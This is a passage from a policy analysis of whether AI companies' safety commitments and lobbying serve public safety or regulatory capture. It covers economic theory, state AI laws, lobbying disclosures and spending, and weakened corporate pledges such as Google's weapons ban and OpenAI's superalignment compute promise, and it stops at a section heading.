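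After the Hugging Face breach, Senator Scott Wiener and the lawmakers behind the New York and Illinois laws, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, called for developers to pace their work on more powerful models until safety research caught up. None of their laws requires this. They asked the companies to agree to it among themselves, with independent verification, in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by Wiener's office.

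## Whether safety rules favour the companies that propose them

In the forestalling model, companies use safety promises to avoid a law. Smaller competitors accuse the leading AI developers of using a reputation for safety to obtain laws, because a law can hurt the developers' rivals more than the developers themselves. A company could do both by opposing rules that would constrain it and backing rules it already meets.

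### Why a company might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Government subsidies attract new companies that claim a share, so existing companies often gain more from a rule that keeps newcomers out. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed a new major carrier since 1938.

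Stigler tested whether railroads had influenced the weight limits that every state had imposed on trucks by the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads but competed less well over long distances. If the railroads had influenced the limits, the limits should have been strictest where rail journeys were short, and Stigler found that they tended to be. But states were also more lenient where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. The railroads apparently got some of what they wanted, but so did other groups.

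A contributor to ProMarket thought Stigler went too far in treating this as the general rule. The economist Sam Peltzman takes a softer position, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Rules that improve health or safety can still favour large companies. Established drug makers can more easily afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. An AI safety law could likewise both protect the public and help Google, so evidence that a large company benefits is not enough to condemn the law.

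Bruce Yandle's 1983 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains how such rules win political support. Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because the closures removed their legal competition for the day. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the moral argument.

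*Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) adds that bootleggers care most about a law's details. In 1977, the Clean Air Act required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did interests tied to dirtier, high-sulphur coal, because power companies now had less reason to pay for cleaner coal. Yandle's warning signs include rules that specify a technology instead of a result, exemptions for existing producers, and stricter requirements for newcomers.

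R Street, a free-market think tank, applies this theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. The theory fits AI less well because one company can be both. Anthropic's published commitments give it moral standing with legislators, and it also competes with the companies that a law would cover.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain why raising a competitor's costs can be more profitable than cutting prices to ruin it. A company that cuts its prices loses money first and may never recover it. Raising the competitor's costs can be cheap, and it lets the company charge more or win customers immediately. They note that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the company that wants it almost nothing. The company profits if the standard raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own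 average cost.

### A $10 million safety programme

Suppose, for illustration, that a law requires every AI developer, whatever its size, to run a safety programme that costs $10 million a year. The market leader has $10 billion in revenue and already runs the programme, so the law adds almost nothing to its costs. A small rival with $100 million in revenue must spend 10% of it on the programme, which could easily be its entire profit. If the rival closes and half its business moves to the leader, the leader gains $50 million a year in revenue.

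Now suppose legislators exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the same cut-off as in California's SB 53.

| Company | Revenue | Runs the programme already? | Added cost if the law covers everyone | Added cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $10 billion | Yes | About zero | About zero |
| Large rival | $1 billion | No | $10 million (1%) | $10 million (1%) |
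| Small rival | $100 million | No | $10 million (10%) | Zero |

The exemption turns the small rival's disadvantage into an advantage, since the leader must now keep paying for a programme that the small rival can do without. A growing company would face a new cost of 2% of revenue when it reached $500 million, which would be unwelcome but would seldom put it out of business. A law like SB 53 is therefore hard to describe as an attack on start-ups, though it could still impose costs on the leader's larger rivals.

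Stigler would probably have expected such an exemption, because small companies have more influence in politics than in an unregulated market. When the government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. But a small AI company's model might be just as dangerous as a large company's. Legislators could base the threshold on what a model can do, but a small company with a very capable model would then have to pay the 10%.

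The effect of a safety rule on competition also depends on whether the costs it imposes rise with sales. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that economists have mostly studied costs that do. A safety programme costs roughly the same however much a company sells, so a rival that stays in business has little reason to raise its prices. The leading company gains mainly if the rival closes or never enters the market. A revenue threshold prevents much of that gain by exempting companies with lower revenue.

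The example also supports a more sympathetic reason a leader might want the law. Before the law, the leader was at a disadvantage for being careful, because it spent $10 million that its rivals saved. If the programme reduces a real danger, the law ends an advantage that the rivals gained by exposing other people to risk, but if the programme is useless, the law only protects the leader. The costs are the same in both cases, so settling the dispute requires judging whether the programme works.

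### Who makes the accusation, and who rejects it

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral and one of the most persistent accusers, argued in June 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026). In September, he called the American safety debate a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and said Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026). The two complaints are hard to reconcile, because strict rules should burden negligent companies more than careful ones. Mensch's argument is stronger if the American companies get to write rules that match what they already do.

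Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he calls the leading companies' plans a cartel and compares them with credit ratings. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms as recognized raters of bonds, without publishing how another firm could qualify. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three firms, and they later gave top ratings to the risky mortgage securities that helped cause the financial crisis. This history is a serious warning for any law that relies on approved evaluators, including Anthropic's draft bill, which would let laboratories pay the evaluators.

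Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and blamed it for state laws he thought were harming start-ups. Regulatory capture means that rules or their enforcement serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Amodei replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers and that SB 53 exempted smaller companies. The exemption is the stronger reply, because Anthropic could value start-ups as customers and still benefit from rules that burden start-ups building competing models.

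R Street accepts that many safety advocates are sincere. It argues that competition gives large developers a motive for regulatory capture, since five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, another ten are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. It adds that these developers have the opportunity because legislators depend on them for technical knowledge. But R Street does not identify a rule that a large developer obtained at a smaller one's expense. It prefers private governance through insurers and voluntary bodies such as the Partnership on AI, but the large technology companies behind the Partnership might then have the same influence with less public scrutiny.

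Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had advocated regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture for doing so. In July 2023, he urged the Senate to regulate AI when Anthropic was well behind OpenAI and rules that favoured the leader might have hurt it. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic did not start advocating regulation to protect a lead.

### The calls to slow down

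Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 made the dispute much sharper. He urged developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and to let evaluators work permanently inside their companies. He also asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

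Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public after two profitable quarters. French finance minister Roland Lescure saw the call for a slowdown as a plan to make "everyone behind them slow down" (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026), in *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*). Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI in Darmstadt, objected that a few large companies would decide what counted as dangerous, choose the inspectors and escape competition law. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face opposed slowing down but liked the proposal for evaluators inside companies.

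Lescure's objection depends on who slows down. Suppose a leader's model scores 100, a follower's scores 80, and each normally gains 10 points a month. If both halve their pace, the gap stays at 20 points. If only the leader does, the follower catches up after four months, when both score 120. A voluntary slowdown by the leaders should therefore help Mistral, which has refused to join. It would hurt Mistral only if a law or some other pressure also slowed the followers.

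On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind these products in federal court in California, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, making subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption, or to any company slowing down on its own.

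The lawsuit alleges collusion among the leaders, which is different from excluding smaller rivals. Collusion would hurt the leaders' customers but could help Cohere, while exclusion would hurt Cohere. Gomez's word "cartel" combines the two complaints.

The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior employees of several laboratories, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and they see it as an early stage of the coordination (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). But the statement also asked the government to support a global slowdown, which is what employees would do if they thought caution would put a single company at too great a disadvantage. Altman's written remark that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before starting work is more useful to the plaintiffs,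 but public agreement with an essay is weak proof of a binding deal.

American law treats lobbying more leniently than private agreements. Salop and Scheffman use the Pennington case as an example of raising rivals' costs, because an industry-wide coal wage agreement hurt small, labour-intensive mines more than large, mechanized ones. In its 1965 ruling on the case, the Supreme Court held that companies may lobby together even if they intend to eliminate competition. A company that wants to burden its rivals therefore takes less legal risk by asking Congress for a rule than by agreeing on one privately.

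### Proposals for a standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body for AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that oversees stockbrokers. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Google's version would be funded by the industry and supervised by the government. Developers would certify each significantly more capable model to the body themselves before releasing it. Musk suggested that rivals, including three or four Chinese companies, test one another's models.

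Such a body could be too weak or too powerful. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other measures, such as a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find. If the body could not require fixes, it would mainly give its members credibility. A powerful body might exclude newcomers, especially if it charged everyone the same fee or based its tests on the leading companies' methods. Publishing how evaluators can qualify would avoid one fault of the 1975 credit-rating system, and fees that rise with revenue would reduce the burden in the $10 million example.

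The largest companies want different rules. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Anthropic favours an agency with the power to block dangerous models, while Google prefers certification. Meta rejects any review before release and warns that even a month's delay could cause the United States to lose its lead. If safety rules reliably protected large companies, Meta should want them too. The disagreement fits better with each company seeking the rules that suit its own business, or with real differences over how dangerous the models are.

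### The dispute over open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Cohere and the biggest AI companies, except Anthropic, signed a letter supporting such models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was behind the letter.

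Open-weight developers have good reason to worry about safety rules. If a law required developers to monitor how people use a model and withdraw it if it proved dangerous, Anthropic could comply fairly easily because it runs Claude on servers it controls. A company that had released its model's weights could not comply however much it spent, and an exemption for companies below a revenue threshold would not help it if it was large.

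But the burden is unequal because nobody can recall a downloaded model, and this is also the main safety argument against releasing a dangerous one. Anthropic's refusal to sign is therefore consistent with both a concern for safety and an interest in limiting competition. Huang has a commercial interest too, since Nvidia sells chips to companies that build and run models. Google backed open-weight models in July and Hassabis supported slower development in September, so the calls to slow down cannot simply be an attack on open weights.

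### Telling sincere support from strategic support

Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, propose ruling out this kind of self-interest as an explanation for a company's support when the rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring the company extra profit. The most persuasive evidence of sincerity would be a company backing a rule that costs it more than it costs its competitors.

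Some of Anthropic's public proposals could work against its own interests. A power to block the most dangerous models would probably affect the company with the most capable models first. Anthropic also favours assigning outside assessors at random, which would stop it from choosing a friendly one. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which would require the most advanced laboratories to accept outside evaluators inside their development process. Small companies would have little to fear from this requirement because it would not apply to them.

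A company can still profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Salop and colleagues show that if a regulation raises the cost of producing an industry's most expensive output, the market price may rise enough to benefit every producer at customers' expense. A legally required slowdown could have a similar effect if it spared the leading companies an expensive race while customers kept paying the same subscriptions. An observer should therefore check both how large the company's costs are and whether it can pass them on.

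Another test of a company's motives is how it responds to amendments. A company that wants safer AI should accept any method that gives the same protection and apply the rule to its own existing models, while one that wants to hurt rivals would probably insist on its own method and oppose exemptions for small competitors. Anthropic passes the test on exemptions because it supported SB 53, but that is little evidence of its intentions towards larger rivals such as Meta and xAI.

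Private drafts are more informative than public proposals, because a company can win public approval by proposing strict rules but must follow the rules that Congress passes. Anthropic's published framework would let an agency block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Its confidential draft bill would allow this only if the harm were also foreseeable and imminent, which would make the rule much less of a burden on Anthropic.

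## What lobbying records and policy positions show

Outsiders could compare Anthropic's published framework with its confidential draft bill only because the draft leaked. Lobbyists make most of their arguments in private, and the law doesn't require companies to disclose those arguments, although it does require them to disclose their spending. Researchers have had to use interviews, news reports, public comments and documents released by governments to find out whether companies bring up their safety commitments when they lobby.

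### What companies have to disclose

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company with its own lobbyists files a report with the US Congress every quarter, and so does any lobbying firm it hires. The report names the client and gives the amount of money, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also lists the lobbyists, the bills and other issues they worked on, and the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they contacted. The company does not have to disclose whether it supported or opposed a bill it lists, or which officials its lobbyists met.

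Some influence falls outside these reports. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for the company, so a chief executive who meets a few senators each year usually does not count. States run their own disclosure systems, so the federal reports leave out most of companies' work on California's bills. They also leave out most advertising aimed at voters, although a company may choose a tax-law accounting method that adds state and grassroots costs to its total.

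The European Union's Transparency Register works differently. An organization must join before its lobbyists can meet commissioners or get a pass to the European Parliament, and it updates its entry once a year. It reports its costs only as a range, but the range includes indirect work such as publicity campaigns. More usefully, commissioners and senior officials publish lists of their meetings with lobbyists, so outsiders can see whom they meet and how often. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites a policy executive at a European think tank who said that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior Commission members held in 2023 were with industry. Nobody could calculate a comparable figure from American lobbying reports. Neither system requires companies to disclose what their lobbyists said.

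### Spending from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic started lobbying in 2023 and spent $210,000 that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, it spent $1.97 million, more than nine times its 2023 total, while OpenAI spent $1.2 million (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Older technology companies still spend far more.

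| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $7.1 million in the first quarter alone |
| Google | $13.1 million or $16.6 million | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | About $5 million |
| Anthropic | Less than in the first half of 2026 | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | A little over $1.1 million in the first half | $2.2 million |

Most of the 2026 figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Fortune (2026) took Meta's first-quarter figure from an analysis by Issue One, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. The comparison for Anthropic comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

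Published totals for Google's 2025 lobbying spending differ. Issue One put its parent company's spending at $16.6 million, according to Raw Story, while *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* repeats Bloomberg's figure of $13.1 million. Double counting may explain part of such gaps. A company's own report already includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same money as income, so anyone who adds all the reports together counts it twice.

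Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), but barely more than the $5.8 million it spent a year earlier (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*). The growth is coming from newer entrants. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than in the same quarter of 2025, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. POGO also reported a 23% rise on the previous quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. Stan's figures for the same three companies total only $4.4 million, so the two series are not interchangeable, though both point to a steep rise.

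These sums show little about lobbying on safety laws. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists worked on its dispute with the Pentagon, export controls, energy infrastructure and permitting, while OpenAI's worked on copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing. Anthropic's list for the second quarter included AI safety standards. But companies do not have to disclose how much they spent on each topic, so safety standards could account for most of Anthropic's $1.97 million or hardly any of it.

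Meta's spending shows that a company can get a hearing in Washington without much of a reputation for safety. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for six companies in the second quarter of 2026, about six for every ten members of Congress. In the first quarter, Google's parent company had 88 lobbyists and Meta had 86. Companies that lobby on this scale have long-standing relationships with officials and many products to lobby about, so a safety framework is probably a minor part of how they get meetings.

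Werner's research on boycotts found that companies with damaged reputations relied more heavily on lobbying, which suggests that a trusted company might be able to lobby less. Anthropic has a stronger reputation for safety than OpenAI, yet it spent more on lobbying in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Reputation may make lobbying more productive and therefore more worth paying for. A simpler explanation is that the dispute with the Pentagon gave Anthropic more to lobby about. The disclosure forms don't show which explanation is right.

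On copyright, officials also hear from well-funded opponents of the AI companies. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers, which wants stronger copyright protection, spent more on registered lobbyists in 2025 than Anthropic did, according to Bloomberg Government. Safety has had fewer paid advocates from outside business. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen in which industry employed 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2023.

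### Money for elections

Anthropic has spent far more on elections than on registered lobbying. By September 2026 it had made two $20 million donations to Public First Action, a campaign group that favours AI regulation (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). The $40 million total is about eleven times what the company reported spending on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

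The super PAC Leading the Future is on the other side. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes pledges of tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Such money can affect legislators before anyone spends it. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed reported that many elected officials took the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

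The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who had led the work on New York's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Groups connected to Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting Bores, including $3 million from Public First Action, and Leading the Future attacked him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state assembly member. Legislators elsewhere might conclude that writing an AI safety law attracts well-funded opposition or well-funded support. The result does not show how much either side's money mattered, because voters were choosing between two Democrats who differed in many ways besides AI.

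Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. That changes who will write AI bills, but it is weak evidence about the effect of AI money, because a national swing towards one party elects candidates a campaign group supported along with many it ignored. Public First Action had also spent little of its money directly by September, apart from its support for Bores. Earle gives the example of an advertisement, costing about $100,000, for Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat who had called government oversight essential.

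Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That is an exaggeration, since Anthropic has donated to supporters of regulation. Its donations also fit the prediction that a company bound by its own promises will back laws that enforce them. But a campaign donation does not commit the company to any clause of a later bill, so Anthropic can fund these supporters and still propose a weaker text than they want.

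OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. Brockman signed the September accord for the company and has also funded a campaign against a legislator who wanted to make safety frameworks compulsory. He spent his own money, not OpenAI's, so the two acts do not prove that the company is insincere. A legislator deciding how much weight to give an OpenAI promise could still reasonably consider both.

### What OpenAI told Brussels

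Comparing a company's public and private arguments requires unpublished documents. In June 2023, Billy Perrigo of TIME reported on a well-known set that the magazine had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. It included a document that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in 2022, during negotiations over the AI Act. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its best-known language model, was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It feared that a proposed change to the Act would place all its general-purpose models in the high-risk category, which carried heavy duties. The version that the Parliament approved in 2023 instead gave such models a separate, shorter list of duties.

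By the time the story appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spent weeks calling for AI regulation to legislators and audiences around the world. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained to TIME that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety work but objected to making that work the legal minimum. If he was right, the company was using its voluntary practices to argue that officials should require less.

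The contrast between Altman's public proposals and the private paper is real but smaller than it may appear. The proposals mostly concerned future models more powerful than any that existed, while the paper concerned whether an existing model belonged in a particular legal category, so a person could consistently hold both views. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied against placing general-purpose models in the high-risk category, so OpenAI's lobbying may not have been decisive. The documents are most useful as evidence that a company can ask for regulation in general while working against the regulation actually proposed. Wei and colleagues cite the TIME report when they observe that many companies support regulation much more in public than in private.

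### Whether officials hear about the commitments

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 sources, one of them a group, in January and February 2024 to learn how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI. Two of the interviewees had worked for Congress, five were academics or researchers, and the rest came from advocacy groups, foundations and think tanks in the United States and Europe. None worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewees looked at a table of possible ways to influence policy, could add others, and then picked the ones they thought mattered most in AI.

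| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that identified it as important, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information, such as withholding details of a model | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

An executive at an American think tank thought that announcements such as Anthropic's scaling policy and the 2023 White House pledge essentially set the agenda for regulation. The leader of another think tank saw them as a way to convince policymakers that companies were building the technology thoughtfully. This person said companies also shared selected examples of responsible practice to suggest that regulation was less necessary and to influence officials' idea of good practice. A former congressional staffer said a large company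 might want its existing practices written into law so that it could avoid new costs while its competitors had to catch up.

These interviews directly support the idea that commitments influence officials. But the table counts how many interviews raised a method, not how often companies use it or how well it works. Showing people a list of methods may also have prompted some of their answers. Wei and colleagues add that this kind of agenda-setting is not always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

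Under the interview study's definition, a harmful policy is regulatory capture only if industry influence caused it. By that standard, most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured. They worried mainly that it would become too weak, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One doubted that legal barriers mattered much when a company already needed a billion dollars to train a model. Since the interviews, three states have passed laws and the leading companies have found plenty of paying customers, so the interviewees might answer differently today.

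Birhane and colleagues sorted the methods companies use to gain influence into 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, political donations, ethics washing and hiring former officials. They then labelled 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion group, and the other 75 came from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

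The frequencies depend heavily on which articles Birhane and colleagues read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the discussion group but only 3% of those from Reuters. The labelling also required considerable judgment. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. The readers settled their differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on. Birhane and colleagues also count a mechanism whether or not it changed a law, so their 249 instances are not 249 cases of capture in Wei's sense. They say their results cannot establish any effect on regulation.

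The most common argument in the news articles was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of them, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%. Arguments for self-regulation, which accept that AI needs rules but prefer voluntary pledges, were among the less common. This suggests that safety promises are a fairly small part of the public case against regulation. They could be a larger part of the private case, because news reports seldom include the letters and briefings that companies give to legislative staff.

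Written comments to federal agencies come closer to those private arguments, and the agencies usually publish them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests concerning AI. After removing very short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, they had 2,664 comments, with more from businesses than from any other group. They used a language model to extract every source cited in the comments and checked its accuracy against 101 comments they had labelled by hand.

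Tran and colleagues found that universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming agencies with technical evidence. Companies that call for evidence-based policy supply rather little evidence when they have a formal chance to do so, which Tran and colleagues consider a possible delaying tactic. It could also mean that companies expect officials to trust their experience, which would be easier with a reputation for safety.

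Organizations of all kinds cited their own work. About half of the business comments did so, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Thirty-eight organizations produced 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses. But when companies cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities. The company figure comes from only 117 citations, so it is tentative and needs further study.

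None of these studies counted how often companies cite their safety commitments to officials, and no other published count appears to exist. Tran and colleagues did not examine why commenters cited a source, and their data would not separate a safety framework on a company's website from the many other websites cited. The known examples are individual documents, such as OpenAI's letters about California's bills and Anthropic's use of its own scaling policy to argue for flexible rules. These show that companies cite their commitments when writing to people with power over a bill, but it is unknown whether they do so routinely or only occasionally.

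Researchers could search the 2,664 comments in the collection for the names of company frameworks and joint pledges, and count how often companies cited their promises to support a new duty or to oppose one. They could then check whether the agency repeated those arguments. Repetition would not prove influence, because agencies often acknowledge comments that they go on to reject. Tran and colleagues cite research on 854 federal rules which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

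### Safety grades and policy positions

Another approach is to compare a company's apparent caution with what it asks legislators to do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their scores. One indicator covers how a company has engaged with proposals for safety regulation. The table lists six companies' overall grades beside positions that they or their leaders took later in the year.

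| Company | Grade | Position on safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Publicly favours an agency that could block dangerous models |
| OpenAI | C | Supports compulsory outside evaluators at the most advanced laboratories |
| Google DeepMind | C | Google prefers an industry-funded body to which developers certify their models |
| Meta | D+ | Rejects any review before release |
| xAI | F | Elon Musk suggests that rivals test one another's models |
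| Mistral | F | Refuses to slow down and accuses rivals of seeking rules that protect them |

Companies with better grades generally accept stricter rules. This could be because safety commitments reflect what a company believes, or because a company already paying for precautions wants its competitors to pay for them too. With only six companies and positions that are hard to rank, the pattern is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The index also counts policy engagement towards the grade, which accounts for a small part of the relationship.

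The institute found that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation, and that stated commitments were therefore an unreliable guide to safety practice. It told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their safety commitments, and criticized several companies for weakening earlier pledges. In the institute's view, a company could therefore earn a fairly good grade while lobbying against the kind of rules that its statements seemed to call for.

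The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so it is not a neutral judge of policy positions. A company that opposed a bill because it was badly written could look irresponsible by the institute's standards. One of the seven graders, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a sponsor of California's SB 53. Companies can also earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. These choices matter less for indicators that readers can check, such as whether a company published its test results.

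The institute stopped collecting evidence two months before OpenAI asked California for a stronger law in August, so the mismatch between OpenAI's promises and its policy positions may have narrowed since. Anthropic avoided the criticism about mismatched positions in July, before the leak of its confidential draft bill, which is weaker than its public proposal.

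## Safety commitments that were later weakened

Outsiders can check the Future of Life Institute's complaint about weakened pledges because companies usually leave the old wording online or log their changes. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to build weapons. That April, OpenAI added a competitor clause to its safety framework, a year after the collapse of a team it had promised a fifth of its computing power. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Some of the reasons the companies gave for these changes are good.

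### Google's ban on weapons work

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018 under pressure from staff who objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees had signed a petition against the contract in April and that dozens resigned in May.

Google's principles included a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which ruled out weapons and anything else built mainly to injure people or to help directly in injuring them. It also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Google would still pursue a technology likely to cause overall harm if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It also still intended to work with the military on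 cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the list with three broad tenets about innovation, responsible development and collaboration. It announced the change in a post, *Responsible AI*, in which it promised to stay consistent with international law and human rights and to judge each piece of work by "carefully assessing whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks". Google had applied that test to one item on the old list and now applied it to everything, including weapons. International law permits many weapons, so a company can comply with it and still build them.

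Google argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and standards bodies had since published common principles. It also said that democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The general-purpose argument is weak because the 2018 pledge covered only technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people. Google could have kept the pledge and still sold ordinary software to an army.

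The argument about democracies is stronger, and the critics mostly did not answer it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) compared the two texts and found the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". In Amnesty International's *Global* (2025), researcher Matt Mahmoudi called the decision a "dangerous precedent". A reader who thinks democracies need AI weapons could accept both criticisms and still side with Google, but might trust its next set of principles less because it had called the 2018 set "concrete standards".

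The Future of Life Institute found that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also retreated from earlier bans on military uses, although Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", its term for ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to the work over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month that the team had never come close to receiving 20%, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team.

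OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had in July 2023, so the amount would not increase as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept the promise, because it published neither its total computing power nor the team's share.

OpenAI never announced a revised promise, so it gave no reasons that critics could answer. A company sets aside a fixed share of its chips for research so that researchers do not have to argue for them each time, yet the team was probably still competing with product teams for scarce chips.

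Constantin reported in 2026 that OpenAI monitors the models it is already training and running, with an overhead of about 20% of computing power. This does not belatedly fulfil the earlier promise, because the superalignment team was supposed to find ways of aligning much more capable models.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

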